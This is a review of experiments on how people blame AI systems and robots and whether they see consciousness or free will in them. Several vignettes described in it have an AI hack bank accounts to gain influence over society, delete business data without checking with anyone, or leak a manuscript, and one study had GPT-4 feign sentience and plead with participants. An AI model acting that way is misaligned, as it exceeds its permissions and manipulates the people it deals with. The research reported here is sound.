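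A 2026 experiment by Mello et al. has a similar limitation. They had 430 people read about the good and bad actions of a home assistant described as highly human-like, slightly human-like or not human-like. A more human-like description increased blame of the assistant. The main evidence about the company is that participants who held the assistant more responsible held the company less responsible (a correlation of −.68). This correlation is strong, but it does not show whether describing the assistant as more human-like made participants hold the company less responsible.

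Negative correlations of this kind are also easy to get when the answers are shares, because a larger share for one party leaves less for the others. In Joo's first study, the company's share of the blame correlated at −.44 with the AI's share and at −.46 with the programmer's. Since the correlation was about as strong for the programmer, the AI figure does not by itself show that companies escape blame because people see a mind in the AI.

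Nguyen and colleagues asked mock jurors to divide the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. They then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. If all the blame assigned to the AI would otherwise have gone to the company, the company's share should have risen by that full amount.

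In most of the judgments that had given the AI some fault (71 of 97), the victim or the user absorbed part of its share when the AI was left out. One juror had given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Without the AI, this juror gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, so the company's share fell. But in most of the judgments where the comparison was possible (69 of 95), the victim and the user together took on no more fault than they would have if the AI's share had been split among the remaining parties in proportion to their original shares.

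Carro and Lagnado had participants judge the AI, its user and its developer on separate scales. When they increased the AI's agency in their stories, judgments of the AI and the user changed significantly, but judgments of the developer did not. The developer's conduct also differed between the stories, from ignoring safety tests to never running them, which could have hidden a small change. When they added a developer to a story that had only a user and an AI, participants judged the user more leniently and the AI much as before. People seem to shift blame between humans more readily than between a human and a machine.

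### Chatbots that claim to suffer

In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the description of the system. Real users are more likely to encounter a claim of consciousness in a conversation with the chatbot. Allen and Caviola tested how people respond to such a claim in *Reluctance to Harm AI*, with 394 Prolific participants. They instructed GPT-4 to act as if it were sentient and had it play an economic game. In each of three rounds, participants could "harm" the chatbot for a small amount of money. It produced a long, vivid account of its pain and pleaded with them to stop if they did, and expressed gratitude and relief if they refrained.

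Few participants were convinced that the chatbot could suffer. Caviola (2025) reports in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* that the average rating of its capacity to suffer was 9.5 out of 100 before the game and 15.1 afterwards. Participants still passed up some of the money they could have earned by harming the chatbot, choosing to harm it in an average of 1.8 out of 3 rounds. They may have felt uneasy about its pleas or disliked choosing an option called "harm". Either way, how people treat a system can depend on more than what they believe about its feelings, and the same may be true of how much they blame it.

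This differs sharply from Corion's 69, partly because participants knew GPT-4 was real, whereas Corion exists only in a story whose author decides what is true. Given Peters's distinction between belief and pretence, a participant who gives Corion a high rating for pain may only be reporting what is true in the story.

But people don't always accept that an AI is sentient when it is described that way in a fictional scenario. Caviola describes an experiment, conducted with Ali Ladak, in which participants imagined a video call in the year 2200 with a new colleague, Emma, who seemed entirely human. They then learned that she was an AI designed to replicate human psychology, and that experts unanimously agreed she had real feelings. Participants still rated her feelings far below a chimpanzee's, and 70% attributed more sentience to an ant than to her.

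Other versions of the story gave participants more reason to believe in Emma's feelings. In one, they worked with her for a year. In another, she was a digital replica of a human brain, and in a third she had a lifelike robotic body. Each change raised her ratings only slightly.

Emma's story differs from Corion's in ways that could explain this. Participants learned about her feelings from experts, whom they could disbelieve, rather than from the narrator. Describing her as a replica also suggested imitation. Participants rated Emma alongside an ant, a chimpanzee and a human, which may have prompted them to think about what real feeling involves. Like Corion's story, Shepherd's text and the Georgia State text present the robots' consciousness as a fact, so they too may have produced more agreement than the same claim would outside a story.

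There appears to be no experiment published in 2025 or 2026 in which a chatbot itself claims or denies being conscious and participants then judge its blame, responsibility or free will. Allen and Caviola measured belief and willingness to harm. Mello et al. had 309 people talk to a chatbot that used more or less human-like language, but they measured trust. They asked about responsibility only in their study of a home assistant described in writing.

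Such an experiment would need many participants if the claim were as unconvincing as GPT-4's. At the rough Georgia State rate of a third of a point of free will per point of belief, a 5.6-point rise in belief would raise free will ratings by about 2 points out of 100. If ratings had a typical spread of 25 points, researchers would need around 5,400 participants for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Comparing a chatbot that claims to be conscious with one that denies it might produce a larger difference in belief, which would reduce the number of participants needed.

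### Separating feeling from human-likeness

The software experiments improve on the robot vignettes in some respects. Joo's stories involve recognisable harms and name the organisations that people might otherwise blame, whereas the Georgia State statements described no wrongdoing. Joo's combined effect on blame (0.36) is larger than the Georgia State estimate for responsibility (0.11), although the confidence intervals overlap.

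The robots' designers tried to vary consciousness while keeping behaviour the same, whereas a persona changes several things at once. A social role may be enough to change how people think about a system's mind. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), presenting real language models as companions affected people's beliefs about the models' mental capacities. Presenting them as machines or tools affected people's trust in the models but not those beliefs.

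In *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, an adviser gives incorrect medical advice that costs a user money. Describing an AI adviser in human-like instead of mechanical terms did not significantly change how much responsibility people assigned it. The description may have done too little to suggest a mind, or Joo's result may have depended on details such as Tony's intentional decisions.

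Researchers could separate these explanations by varying a system's persona and its described feelings independently, much as Pauketat and colleagues varied sentience and autonomy. For example, some participants would read about a version of Tony who plays the guitar but feels nothing, and others about a nameless program that feels pain. All versions would do the same things and have the same ability to perceive and decide. If perceived feeling increases blame, people should blame the nameless program more when it feels pain than when it doesn't. If the persona increases blame, they should blame Tony more than the nameless program even when both feel nothing.

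## How much people blame machines when consciousness is not mentioned

People blame machines even when no one describes the machine's feelings or gives it a persona, though either may raise its share of the blame. In an early laboratory study, researchers programmed a talking robot called Robovie to lie to college students about how many items they had found in a scavenger hunt. According to Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm*, most of the students held Robovie morally accountable, though less than a human and more than a vending machine.

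In later studies, participants also blame machines when consciousness is not mentioned. This doesn't settle whether people need to think a machine is conscious before they blame it, because participants may assume that it is. The most useful studies also measure which mental states, if any, participants think the machine has.

### A robot that knows the risk

In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart (2021) suggest that people blame AI systems because they think the systems can have guilty states of mind, such as knowing about a risk. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested this idea with 513 US participants from Mechanical Turk. In their story, Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is either an employee, a subcontracting company or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence,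 which can make its own decisions".

The versions of the story also differed in whether Jarvis knows about the pollution and whether anyone gets hurt. In a dry season many people fall seriously ill, while in a rainy one the fertiliser washes away harmlessly. Each participant read one of the 12 versions, chosen at random. The researchers deliberately chose a case simple enough that an AI could cause the damage without being conscious or having free will.

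Knowledge had a large effect on blame (partial eta squared = .219, d of about 1.06). Whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot had a small effect on blame (partial eta squared = .038) and no detectable effect on how wrong the action seemed. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company, which they blamed about equally.

Participants also attributed similar states of mind to all three agents. They agreed that Jarvis knew about the pollution when they were told it did, but on average they denied that Jarvis wanted it. So they saw the robot, like the employee, as reckless rather than malicious.

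Stuart and Kneer predicted that people would be reluctant to say that a robot really knows anything, so they asked participants to rate four statements: that Jarvis knew it would pollute the groundwater, that it "knew" this (in quotation marks), that it had information about it, and that it was aware of it. Participants did not favour the cautious versions any more for the robot than for the human or the company (p = .39). Stuart and Kneer conclude that people genuinely attribute knowledge to robots.

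This conclusion is too strong. The story states that Jarvis knows, so participants may only be repeating it, as they may have done with Corion's feelings. They also rated each statement separately, so they never had to choose between real and metaphorical knowledge. Even someone who sincerely thinks the robot is aware of the pollution may mean this only in the access sense.

The researchers were surprised to find that participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. The evidence is borderline for the robot that knew (p = .047) and for the one that didn't (p = .078), but combining the two gives a p of about .008. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once someone is hurt, people want to hold a human responsible, so they play down the robot's guilt. Consistent with this, when people fell ill, participants rated the robot's knowledge lower than the employee's, although the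 story said that both knew. Judgments about a machine's mind may therefore partly depend on whom people want to blame.

### Responsibility without awareness

*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) tested more directly whether blame requires perceived awareness, by asking 3,315 US residents from Mechanical Turk about both. Each read about a harmful act in medicine or war by an AI program, a robot or a human. The agent was either supervised or completely autonomous. Participants then rated the agent's responsibility, its awareness and how much punishment it deserved on a four-point scale, which, judging by the averages, ran from 0 to 3.

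| Rating | AI programs and robots | Humans | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 | 0.85 |
| Punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 | 0.92 |
| Awareness | 0.54 | 1.92 | 1.47 |

People assigned the machines about 60% as much responsibility and punishment as the humans, but only 28% as much awareness. The standard deviations show that these averages don't come only from a split between people who see awareness in machines and punish them and people who do neither.

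If every answer was 0, 1, 2 or 3, at least 27% of participants must have held a machine responsible while giving it the lowest possible rating for awareness. The awareness ratings averaged 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.88, which is possible only if at least 63% of participants answered 0. Similarly, the responsibility ratings (a standard deviation of 1.16) are possible only if at least 64% gave the machine some responsibility. These percentages add up to 127%, so at least 27% of participants must be in both groups. The same calculation shows that at least 20% wanted some punishment for a machine whose awareness they rated 0.

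Perceived awareness may still make a difference. In a mediation analysis, Lima and colleagues found that participants saw robots as very slightly less aware than AI programs, and that this accounted for small differences in responsibility and punishment. But many people evidently don't require awareness to blame a machine.

It is less clear what participants wanted punishment to achieve. On a scale apparently running from −2 to 2, they doubted on average that punishing a machine would satisfy the wish for retribution (−0.89) or deter it from future offences (−0.75). They were more hopeful that it could learn from its mistakes (0.55). Lima and colleagues suggest that people may want to punish machines mainly to reform them, but their data give little support to this. People who expected reform were no keener on punishment than others (a correlation of −.02), while people who thought punishment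 would deter the machine or satisfy retribution wanted more of it (correlations of .34 and .28).

### What the word "robot" adds

Industrial accidents are a harder test because the machine makes no obvious decision. *Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023) had participants read about accidents such as one at a car plant, where a machine moving a metal rod along the production line impales a worker's shoulder. The descriptions differed only in whether they called the machine an "autonomous robot" or just a "machine".

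The first experiment had 145 participants and the second 143, all from Prolific. Each person read about eight of 24 accidents, four with each label. The researchers measured perceived agency with six statements, such as that the machine can exert self-control. They measured blame with three: that the machine caused the accident, is morally responsible and is blameworthy. Participants rated every statement on a seven-point scale.

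| Effect of "autonomous robot" instead of "machine", in points | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agency | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Blame of the machine | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Perceived experience | Not measured | 0.01 |
| Blame of the safety manager | 0.03 (not significant) | Not measured |

The label made people blame the machine slightly more, but not because they thought it could feel more. Ratings of experience, the capacity to feel, were close to the minimum for both labels, and the confidence interval for the difference was only −0.02 to 0.04.

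Feeling might still affect blame if people saw it in a machine, as Dawtry and Callan also point out. Their estimate of the link between perceived experience and blame is imprecise. With perceived agency held constant, an extra point of experience could go with anything from 0.27 points less blame to 0.39 points more.

The blame scale also has a weakness, because one of its three statements is about causing the accident. If the label affected only that statement in the first experiment, it would have had to raise the statement's rating by about 0.9 of a point to produce the whole effect. The third experiment left the statement out.

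In that experiment, 282 people read about an armed military robot with either advanced or more basic sensing, planning and independence. During a confusing raid, the robot fires its machine gun and kills a teenage girl. The advanced description raised perceived agency from 3.15 to 4.24 (d = 0.99) and blame of the robot from 2.95 to 3.53 (d = 0.33). The description caused the extra blame, but not necessarily only by raising perceived agency. Average blame was below the midpoint of 4 even for the advanced robot, but about 5 for the commanding officer in both versions.

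### Systems that people know about

The machines in these stories are fictional, but people also consider some real AI systems capable of doing wrong. When Ladak and colleagues had participants rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, they also measured *moral agency* by asking how wrong it would be for each entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome.

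A Tesla Full Self-Driving car averaged 55 out of 100 for blame, about the same as a chimpanzee, and ChatGPT scored about the same as a cat. The Roomba vacuum cleaner scored lowest among the AI systems, at 23, while an adult human scored 94. A plate scored 9, so not every point on the scale reflects serious blame.

The moral agency ranking doesn't match how much people think each system can feel or plan. The robot puppy Jennie had the highest experience rating of any AI system, yet it scored clearly lower than the Tesla on moral agency. Cicero, which plays the strategy game Diplomacy, had the highest rating for ordinary agency, but only two AI systems scored lower on moral agency. Ladak and colleagues suggest that the stakes matter, since a car can kill someone and a game-playing program usually can't.

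Within the AI systems, however, perceived experience did predict moral agency. In a statistical model, a system rated zero for both agency and experience had a predicted moral agency score of about 32. Each extra point of agency added 0.28, and each extra point of experience added 0.26. When the researchers included the other 12 entities, the figure for experience in AI systems fell to about 0.10. These are only associations between people's answers, but they suggest that perceived feeling may matter to the minority who think AI systems can feel. Dawtry and Callan's experiment could hardly detect such an effect.

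Control had a clearer effect in Carro and Lagnado's 2026 experiments on hacked bank accounts. The AI's average blame rose from 47 out of 100 when its user ordered the break-in to 74 when the user asked only for money and the AI chose how to get it. Blame was about the same, at 73, in a third version where the AI also chose the goal because it reasoned that money would increase its influence over society.

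Another experiment reversed the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking.

| Who broke into the accounts | Cause (0 to 100) | Blame (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| AI told to hack them | 62 | 47 |
| Human told to hack them | 84 | 87 |
| AI told only to make money | 80 | 74 |
| Human told only to make money | 93 | 94 |

Blame was about as high as causal responsibility for humans in both cases, but lower for the AI, especially when it was following orders. Participants seem to have excused the AI, but not humans, for following orders, perhaps because a human can refuse. The comparison between humans and AI is less reliable than the comparison between the AI's levels of control, because the researchers recruited the two sets of participants separately. However, recruitment is unlikely to explain a 40-point difference in blame for following the same order.

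### Who should pay

People can blame a machine and still expect someone else to compensate the victim. Participants in Lima and colleagues' survey opposed letting AI systems and robots own assets (−0.96 on a scale from −2 to 2), although a machine without assets cannot pay compensation. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more.

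Their own 2026 experiment with mock jurors separates fault from payment more carefully. Before judging any case, the jurors learned three tests for legal fault, none of which mentions consciousness: whether a party had failed to take reasonable care, whether the harm would have happened without its conduct, and whether the harm was foreseeable. Each juror then judged two of four cases.

Of the 190 jurors whose answers qualified for this analysis, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. They did so most often when an AI leaked an unpublished manuscript (40% of judgments) or deleted business data (37%). They did so less often in cases about a voice-cloning scam (16%) or a harmful diet plan (10%). One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the data without checking with anyone first. Another gave it 35% but noted that it could delete files only because the company's settings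 allowed it to.

Most jurors gave the AI no fault, in contrast to the high blame ratings in Carro and Lagnado's experiments. One likely reason is that the jurors had to divide 100% of the fault among the parties, while Carro and Lagnado's participants rated each party separately.

The researchers later showed jurors how their percentages would translate into money. Some jurors had learned rules with a sharp threshold, such as one under which a victim with half or more of the fault receives nothing. Only 10 of their 258 judgments then crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had learned rules without one. A combined analysis found a small shift of 3.9 percentage points in favour of victims, but jurors mostly did not adjust their view of who was at fault to change who would pay.

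People may also blame a machine more without blaming humans less. In Dawtry and Callan's experiments, participants did not place noticeably less blame on the safety manager, or on the officer and the operator of the military robot, when the machine seemed more capable. This fits Joo's persona experiments, which found only weak evidence that companies escape blame.

### Full blame or something thinner

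One interpretation of these results is that people can blame a machine simply because it knows what it is doing and controls what it does. This would explain why they blamed the robot more when it knew about the pollution, and the AI more when it chose to hack the accounts than when its user told it to. Theories on which responsibility doesn't require consciousness similarly hold that knowledge and control are enough for an agent to be responsible.

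The company in the fertiliser story provides some support. Participants blamed it as much as the human employee, and Ladak and colleagues found that people rate corporations very high on moral agency but low on experience. So machines are not the only things people will blame while thinking they feel little. But a company consists of people who can feel, and participants may have had its managers in mind.

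Alternatively, people may use "blame" in a weaker sense for machines, as when we blame a traffic jam for making us late without thinking that it did anything wrong. In *Crossed Wires*, Sytsma (2021) describes the view that ordinary language has two concepts of blame, one purely descriptive and the other distinctively moral and applicable only to certain agents, and asks whether ordinary concepts work this way.

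The descriptive concept can't explain all of these findings if it just means causing something. Participants in the fertiliser study assigned more blame to the robot that knew than to the one that didn't, although both caused the same pollution. Carro and Lagnado's participants rated an AI that followed orders noticeably lower on blame than on causal responsibility.

But in a more plausible, thin sense, blaming a machine means judging that it performed badly. A robot that ignores information about a danger works worse than one that never had the information. Someone could criticise it for this and want engineers to correct it without resenting it or thinking it deserves to suffer. By contrast, Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021) treat blame as a reactive attitude, like forgiveness.

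One of Carro and Lagnado's results fits the thin sense particularly well. They split the AI into a language model that interprets the user's request and plans the theft, and a software tool that carries out the transfers. When the user had asked only for money, participants blamed the tool more than the language model (79 versus 70). If blame depended mainly on understanding, we would expect the language model to get more. Participants seem to have considered which part was closest to the harm.

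The evidence on punishment is harder to interpret. Lima and colleagues' participants doubted that punishing a machine would satisfy retribution, even though wanting to punish it seems to go beyond criticizing a faulty product. In *People may punish not blame robots*, Lee and colleagues studied reactions to an emotional or unemotional robot that admits wrongdoing. Online participants seemed more willing to punish a robot than to blame it, and a perceived lack of emotion contributed more to this than perceived agency. Participants who met the robot in a laboratory were unwilling to do either. In the Robovie study, also done in a laboratory, students often became visibly upset with the robot. Survey answers may therefore not predict how people treat a robot in front of them, and the two laboratory studies had different results.

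Researchers could distinguish the two interpretations by asking about each part of blame separately. Participants would consider the same accident for a human, a company, a robot and an ordinary faulty machine, and rate whether each one caused it, made a bad decision, ought to feel guilty, deserves to suffer, and is someone it makes sense to resent. If people blame machines in the thin sense, the robot should score fairly high on the first two questions and close to the faulty machine on the other three. If knowledge and control are enough for full blame, a robot that has both should score well above the faulty machine on all five.

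Stuart and Kneer's test of metaphorical language would be more informative if it covered blame as well as knowledge. Participants would have to say whether the robot really deserves blame or whether "blame" is just a convenient way to describe what went wrong.

A third experiment could vary knowledge and consciousness independently and keep the robot's behaviour the same. If describing the robot as conscious increased resentment and the wish to see it suffer, but left ordinary blame ratings unchanged, the ratings probably measure something less than full blame. If consciousness affected none of these answers while knowledge increased all of them, that would be good evidence that people can fully blame a machine without thinking it is conscious.

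## What people take "conscious" to mean, and which belief drives which

Telling the Georgia State students that robots are conscious raised free will ratings by 0.31 of a point. The students may have concluded that the robots have feelings and therefore care what happens. Or they may have taken "conscious" to mean that the robots know what they are doing and control it, which is close to saying that they have free will. Nahmias and colleagues favour the first explanation because of their mediation analysis.

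### How the mediation analysis adds up

For each belief about the robots, the analysis multiplies two numbers. The first is how much the claim raised the belief. The second is how much higher free will ratings were for each extra point of that belief, among people who read the same text and gave the same ratings for the other beliefs. The product is the part of the effect that supposedly passes through the belief.

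| Belief about the robots | Rise caused by the claim | Free will per extra point of belief | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive emotions | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.148 |
| Basic emotions | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.112 |
| Conscious sensation | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.036 |
| Effect left over | | | 0.003 |
| Sum | | | 0.30 |

The sum matches the total effect of 0.31 apart from rounding. The two kinds of emotion account for 0.26 of it. Sensation accounts for very little, although the claim changed beliefs about sensation the most.

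Nahmias and colleagues call this full mediation because almost no effect of the claim remains once the three beliefs are held constant. But the confidence interval for the remaining effect runs from −0.26 to 0.26, so most of the claim's effect could still have come through something other than those beliefs.

The contributions of the separate beliefs are uncertain too. The intervals implied by the reported t values are about 0.02 to 0.28 for reactive emotions, −0.01 to 0.23 for basic emotions and −0.06 to 0.13 for sensation. The last two overlap considerably, so the analysis doesn't establish that basic emotions matter more than sensations. The sensation items were also about things like music and soft blankets, not pain, and the statement that the robots can suffer was part of the basic emotion scale. Someone could easily think that an agent must be able to suffer to be free, but that it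 doesn't need to enjoy soft blankets.

### The second link is not randomised

The study randomized which text each student read, but not how much emotion each student then saw in the robots. The second link therefore has the same selection problem as comparing people who say a robot is conscious with people who say it is not.

Suppose the claim raises everyone's emotion rating by 0.5 and everyone's free will rating by 0.3, and neither belief affects the other. Suppose also that some people give machines higher ratings in general, and that this tendency accounts for half the variation in each rating among readers of the same text. If the two ratings have the same spread, a reader who rates emotion one point higher than another reader of that text will rate free will half a point higher on average. A mediation analysis would multiply that 0.5 by the claim's 0.5 effect on emotion and wrongly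 attribute 0.25 of the 0.3 effect on free will to emotion.

Leaving reasoning out of the analysis could have had a similar result. The researchers included only beliefs that the claim had significantly changed, and reasoning was not among them. But students who thought the robots could reason probably also tended to see emotion and free will in them, so an effect attributed to belief in emotion may be due to belief in reasoning.

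The analysis also can't show which belief came first. Reactive emotions predict free will with a t value of 4.06, but predicting reactive emotions from free will, with everything else in the analysis held constant, would give the same t value.

Some of the statements make the reverse order quite plausible. One is that the robots can feel guilt when they do wrong. A student who thinks robots only follow their programs, and so never really do wrong, has a reason to reject this statement whatever they believe about robot feelings. Regret and pride similarly suggest there was a choice to regret or be proud of.

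The same group's later experiments with robots and aliens varied emotion, sensation and intelligence. Emotion mattered most, which supports the caring account more directly than the mediation analysis does. But an intelligent machine may still lack control over a particular act, so varying intelligence does not show what readers assume about control.

### Awake, aware and in control

Sytsma and Snater start from a conflict between two bodies of research. One suggests that most people without philosophical training do not use the concept of phenomenal consciousness. Sytsma and Machery had argued that existing studies failed to show that ordinary people have it. The other suggests that the same people treat phenomenal consciousness as essential for free will.

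Sytsma and Snater propose that participants in the free will studies took "conscious" to mean awake, aware and in control, rather than phenomenally conscious. If so, telling participants that a robot is conscious would imply that it has some of the abilities they look for in a free agent.

Dictionary definitions give this some support. Those that Sytsma and Snater collected include "aware of what one is doing" and "deliberate; intentional". But the same dictionaries also list "felt" and "personally felt", so ordinary English has the phenomenal sense too.

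Philosophers also connect "conscious" with control. In *Dual-System Theory and the Role of Consciousness*, Schlosser (2020) argues that an action is intentional only if a conscious intention starts and guides it or it comes from a suitable habit that the agent consciously formed or endorsed.

How people use the word supports this. Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, found 21,011 uses of "consciousness" in a large collection of American English, but about 13,000 were in academic articles and scientific blogs. Many other uses just mean being awake. In a database of conversations with children and adolescents, children used "hurt" 4,348 times, but Reuter found only one use of a word like "conscious", by a nine-year-old reading a story.

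But people can have an idea without having a general word for it. A child who says "hurt" is talking about a feeling. So Reuter recommends asking about particular states, such as pain or joy, instead of consciousness in general. The Georgia State text partly does this, since it mentions pain, colours and emotions.

Even the word "pain" can mislead, because many people seem to think of pain as something in the body. Reuter describes an experiment, conducted with Sytsma, about soldiers who are badly injured in battle but feel nothing until it is over. 70.2% of participants said that during the battle, the injured soldier has pain but does not feel it. The Georgia State text says that the robots actually *feel* pain, which is much harder to misread. If it had said only that they *have* pain, readers might have thought of damage.

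### Duplicates of oneself

Sytsma and Snater also ran the study in which 886 people judged a duplicate of themselves. They recruited participants with advertisements for a free personality test. In one version of the scenario, scientists scan the participant's body and brain, then put a perfect computer simulation of the brain into an android that looks just like the participant. In the other, the scientists copy the participant molecule by molecule.

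Participants rated 25 statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings for some of them, with p-values uncorrected for the number of comparisons.

| The duplicate would... | Android | Biological copy | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| feel pain when injured | 4.25 | 4.88 | < .001 |
| have emotions | 4.40 | 4.79 | .010 |
| have self-consciousness | 4.44 | 4.75 | .022 |
| have free will | 4.35 | 4.62 | .058 |
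| be conscious | 4.70 | 4.79 | .49 |
| be responsible for its actions | 4.88 | 4.95 | .60 |
| see colours | 5.61 | 5.66 | .67 |

After correction for all 25 comparisons, pain is the only one of these that differs significantly. (The copy also scored higher for being alive and for deserving human rights.) The near-equal ratings for responsibility, discussed earlier, are evidence against the idea that responsibility depends heavily on felt pain.

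The results count less against the caring account of free will. The 0.27-point difference in free will is in the direction the account predicts, and is nearly as large as the 0.31 points at Georgia State. Its confidence interval runs from a d of about 0 to 0.26. A researcher looking for any difference across 25 statements should correct for multiple comparisons, but one who had predicted this difference would use the uncorrected p of .058, which is inconclusive. The story about the biological copy also said that scientists could not duplicate a soul or other nonphysical part of the person. This may have led readers who believe in souls to rate the copy lower, making the difference smaller.

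In the study's other analysis, Sytsma and Snater examined which ratings go together across people. They used hierarchical clustering, which joins the statements with the most similar patterns of ratings, then joins the resulting groups, until all the statements form a tree. They did this in four ways, varying the measure of similarity and the rule for joining groups.

In all four trees, free will was in the same medium-sized group as being conscious, having self-consciousness and being aware of oneself. Emotions and moods were usually further away, although in one tree they were in the group closest to free will's group. Pain and seeing colours were always in different large groups. This suggests that ordinary people don't see them as two cases of the same thing, although philosophers usually treat both as examples of phenomenal consciousness.

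The results were similar among the 342 participants who passed a demanding attention test and the 102 native English speakers from North America with little or no training in philosophy. In both smaller samples, being responsible for one's actions was also close to free will.

The trees fit the view that people connect free will with awareness more than with emotion. But the ratings did not form very distinct groups. They scored 0.59 on a standard measure of clustering, not far above the usual threshold of 0.5 for meaningful clusters. The analysis also describes only which answers go together, so it is no better than the mediation analysis at showing which belief causes which.

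### How Nahmias and colleagues could reply

The 25 statements about the duplicates did not include guilt, shame, pride or regret. These reactive emotions had the strongest link to free will in the mediation analysis. People could therefore associate free will more closely with guilt than with self-awareness, and the trees would not show it.

Nahmias and colleagues also have evidence against the idea that students took "conscious" to mean aware and in control. If they had, they should have rated the conscious robots higher for reasoning and reflection, a scale that covers planning and deliberating, and for understanding minds, which covers being aware of one's own thoughts. Calling the robots conscious did not detectably raise either rating. The text also said that the nonconscious robots do the same things in just the same ways, which should discourage readers from thinking that those robots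 have less control.

This is a good reply, but the scales do not settle the matter. The confidence intervals for both include effects larger than the estimated effect on free will. More importantly, neither scale includes a statement about control, while the free will scale includes two. One is that the robots control their actions, and the other compares their control with their programmers'. A student who took "conscious" to mean "in control" could have raised the free will score just by agreeing with these.

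The researchers could check this with their existing data. If "conscious" suggests control, the claim should have raised ratings of the control statements more than ratings of the other statements on the free will scale. If it suggests feeling and caring instead, there is no obvious reason to expect this pattern.

Sytsma and Snater's objection is more serious for the wallet experiment, because of Shepherd's clause about deliberation.

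### From agency to consciousness

Björnsson and Shepherd tested the opposite direction with their deterministic and indeterministic humanoids. In all three experiments, participants thought the indeterministic humanoid, which can respond to the same inputs in different ways, was more likely to be conscious. The effect (d) was about 0.97 among 78 people in the first experiment, 0.76 among 79 in the second and 0.34 among 152 in the third. The third experiment also asked about free will, choice and other aspects of agency. Its effect may have been smaller because some participants expressed their doubts about the deterministic humanoid in those answers instead of in the one about consciousness.

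Another 148 people in the third experiment read the versions in which scientists can or cannot predict and control the humanoids. The table shows their average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Statement about the humanoids | Deterministic | Indeterministic | Controllable | Uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They deliberate and make choices | 2.33 | 4.06 | 3.59 | 4.26 |
| They have free will | 1.96 | 3.38 | 2.91 | 3.90 |
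| They are morally responsible | 2.23 | 3.50 | 3.27 | 3.51 |
| Beliefs and desires explain what they do | 2.54 | 3.66 | 3.54 | 3.69 |
| They know right from wrong | 2.64 | 3.41 | 3.47 | 3.62 |
| They are probably conscious | 3.08 | 3.71 | 3.56 | 3.38 |

Indeterminism raised ratings of choice and free will much more than ratings of consciousness. We would expect this if readers first revised their opinion of the humanoids as agents and then drew a conclusion about consciousness.

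The other two versions complicate this explanation. When the humanoids were free from the scientists' control, people rated their free will a full point higher but their consciousness slightly lower, though the drop in consciousness wasn't significant. Seeing a machine as freer evidently doesn't always make people see it as more conscious. Björnsson and Shepherd suggest that these versions may have drawn attention to the scientists and away from the humanoids' inner lives.

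The researchers compared many models of the deterministic and indeterministic versions to work out how the text influenced the consciousness rating. Each model specifies which ratings influence which others. They scored the models with the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which favours models that fit the data well and penalises each influence they assume. A difference of 2 to 6 between two scores counts as positive evidence for the better model, 6 to 10 as strong and more than 10 as very strong.

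The best model in which at least one judgment of agency influences judgments of consciousness scored about 3.6 points better than the best model without such an influence. If the two models seemed equally likely beforehand, the first is now about six times as likely as the second. There was weaker evidence, a difference of about 2.5 points, that judgments of indeterminism don't directly influence judgments of consciousness.

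The models gave very strong evidence that judgments of free will and consciousness are directly connected, with a difference of about 20, but didn't clearly show which drives the other. For knowing right from wrong, the difference was about 40, and the direction was again unclear. Björnsson and Shepherd note that people may think moral knowledge requires consciousness. Nahmias and colleagues mention a philosophical version of this idea, from Shepherd and Levy, that an agent must be phenomenally conscious to understand why pleasure and pain matter.

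All these comparisons assume that nothing important is missing from the models. They may well be missing people's general generosity towards machines, which would make all the ratings rise and fall together. Björnsson and Shepherd raise the possibility that people have a single overall impression of agency, and that the small differences between the ratings are noise.

It is also odd that determinism should affect people's judgments of consciousness, since a being could plainly feel pain in a deterministic world. One explanation is that people's idea of an agent includes both freedom and feeling. Björnsson and Shepherd cite an experiment by Arico and colleagues in which participants judged as quickly as possible whether various things have feelings. They were slower to deny feelings to insects than to vehicles, perhaps because seeing an agent inclined them to say yes. Another explanation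 is that a machine that does the same thing every time sounds simple, and simple machines seem neither free nor conscious.

Whichever is right, the experiments support the earlier suggestion that some people say a robot is conscious because they first decided it acts freely.

### The mind people see in a robot that does harm

A machine's actions can also change how much mind people see in it. Swiderska and Küster (2020), in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, showed participants a care robot with an elderly man who is about to fall. They measured perceived agency and experience, and used two statements about being conscious of oneself and of the surrounding world to measure perceived consciousness.

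- In the first experiment, 125 people read that the robot either attacks the man or fails to support him. They attributed less agency (d of about 0.46) and less consciousness (0.39) to the robot that attacks, but not detectably less experience.
- In the second, 112 people saw a picture of the robot attacking with a club, reaching out to help or doing nothing. They gave the helpful robot more experience (3.39 out of 7) than the attacker (2.67) or the passive robot (2.42). Agency and consciousness did not differ significantly.
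- In the third, 129 people watched an animation in which a robot or a human either kicks the man or runs to help. The attacker received less agency (0.87), consciousness (0.75) and experience (0.47), and there was no sign that this depended on whether it was a robot or a human.

Swiderska and Küster interpret these results as dehumanisation, in which people deny a human-like mind to those who do harm. Earlier studies found something similar for harmful humans.

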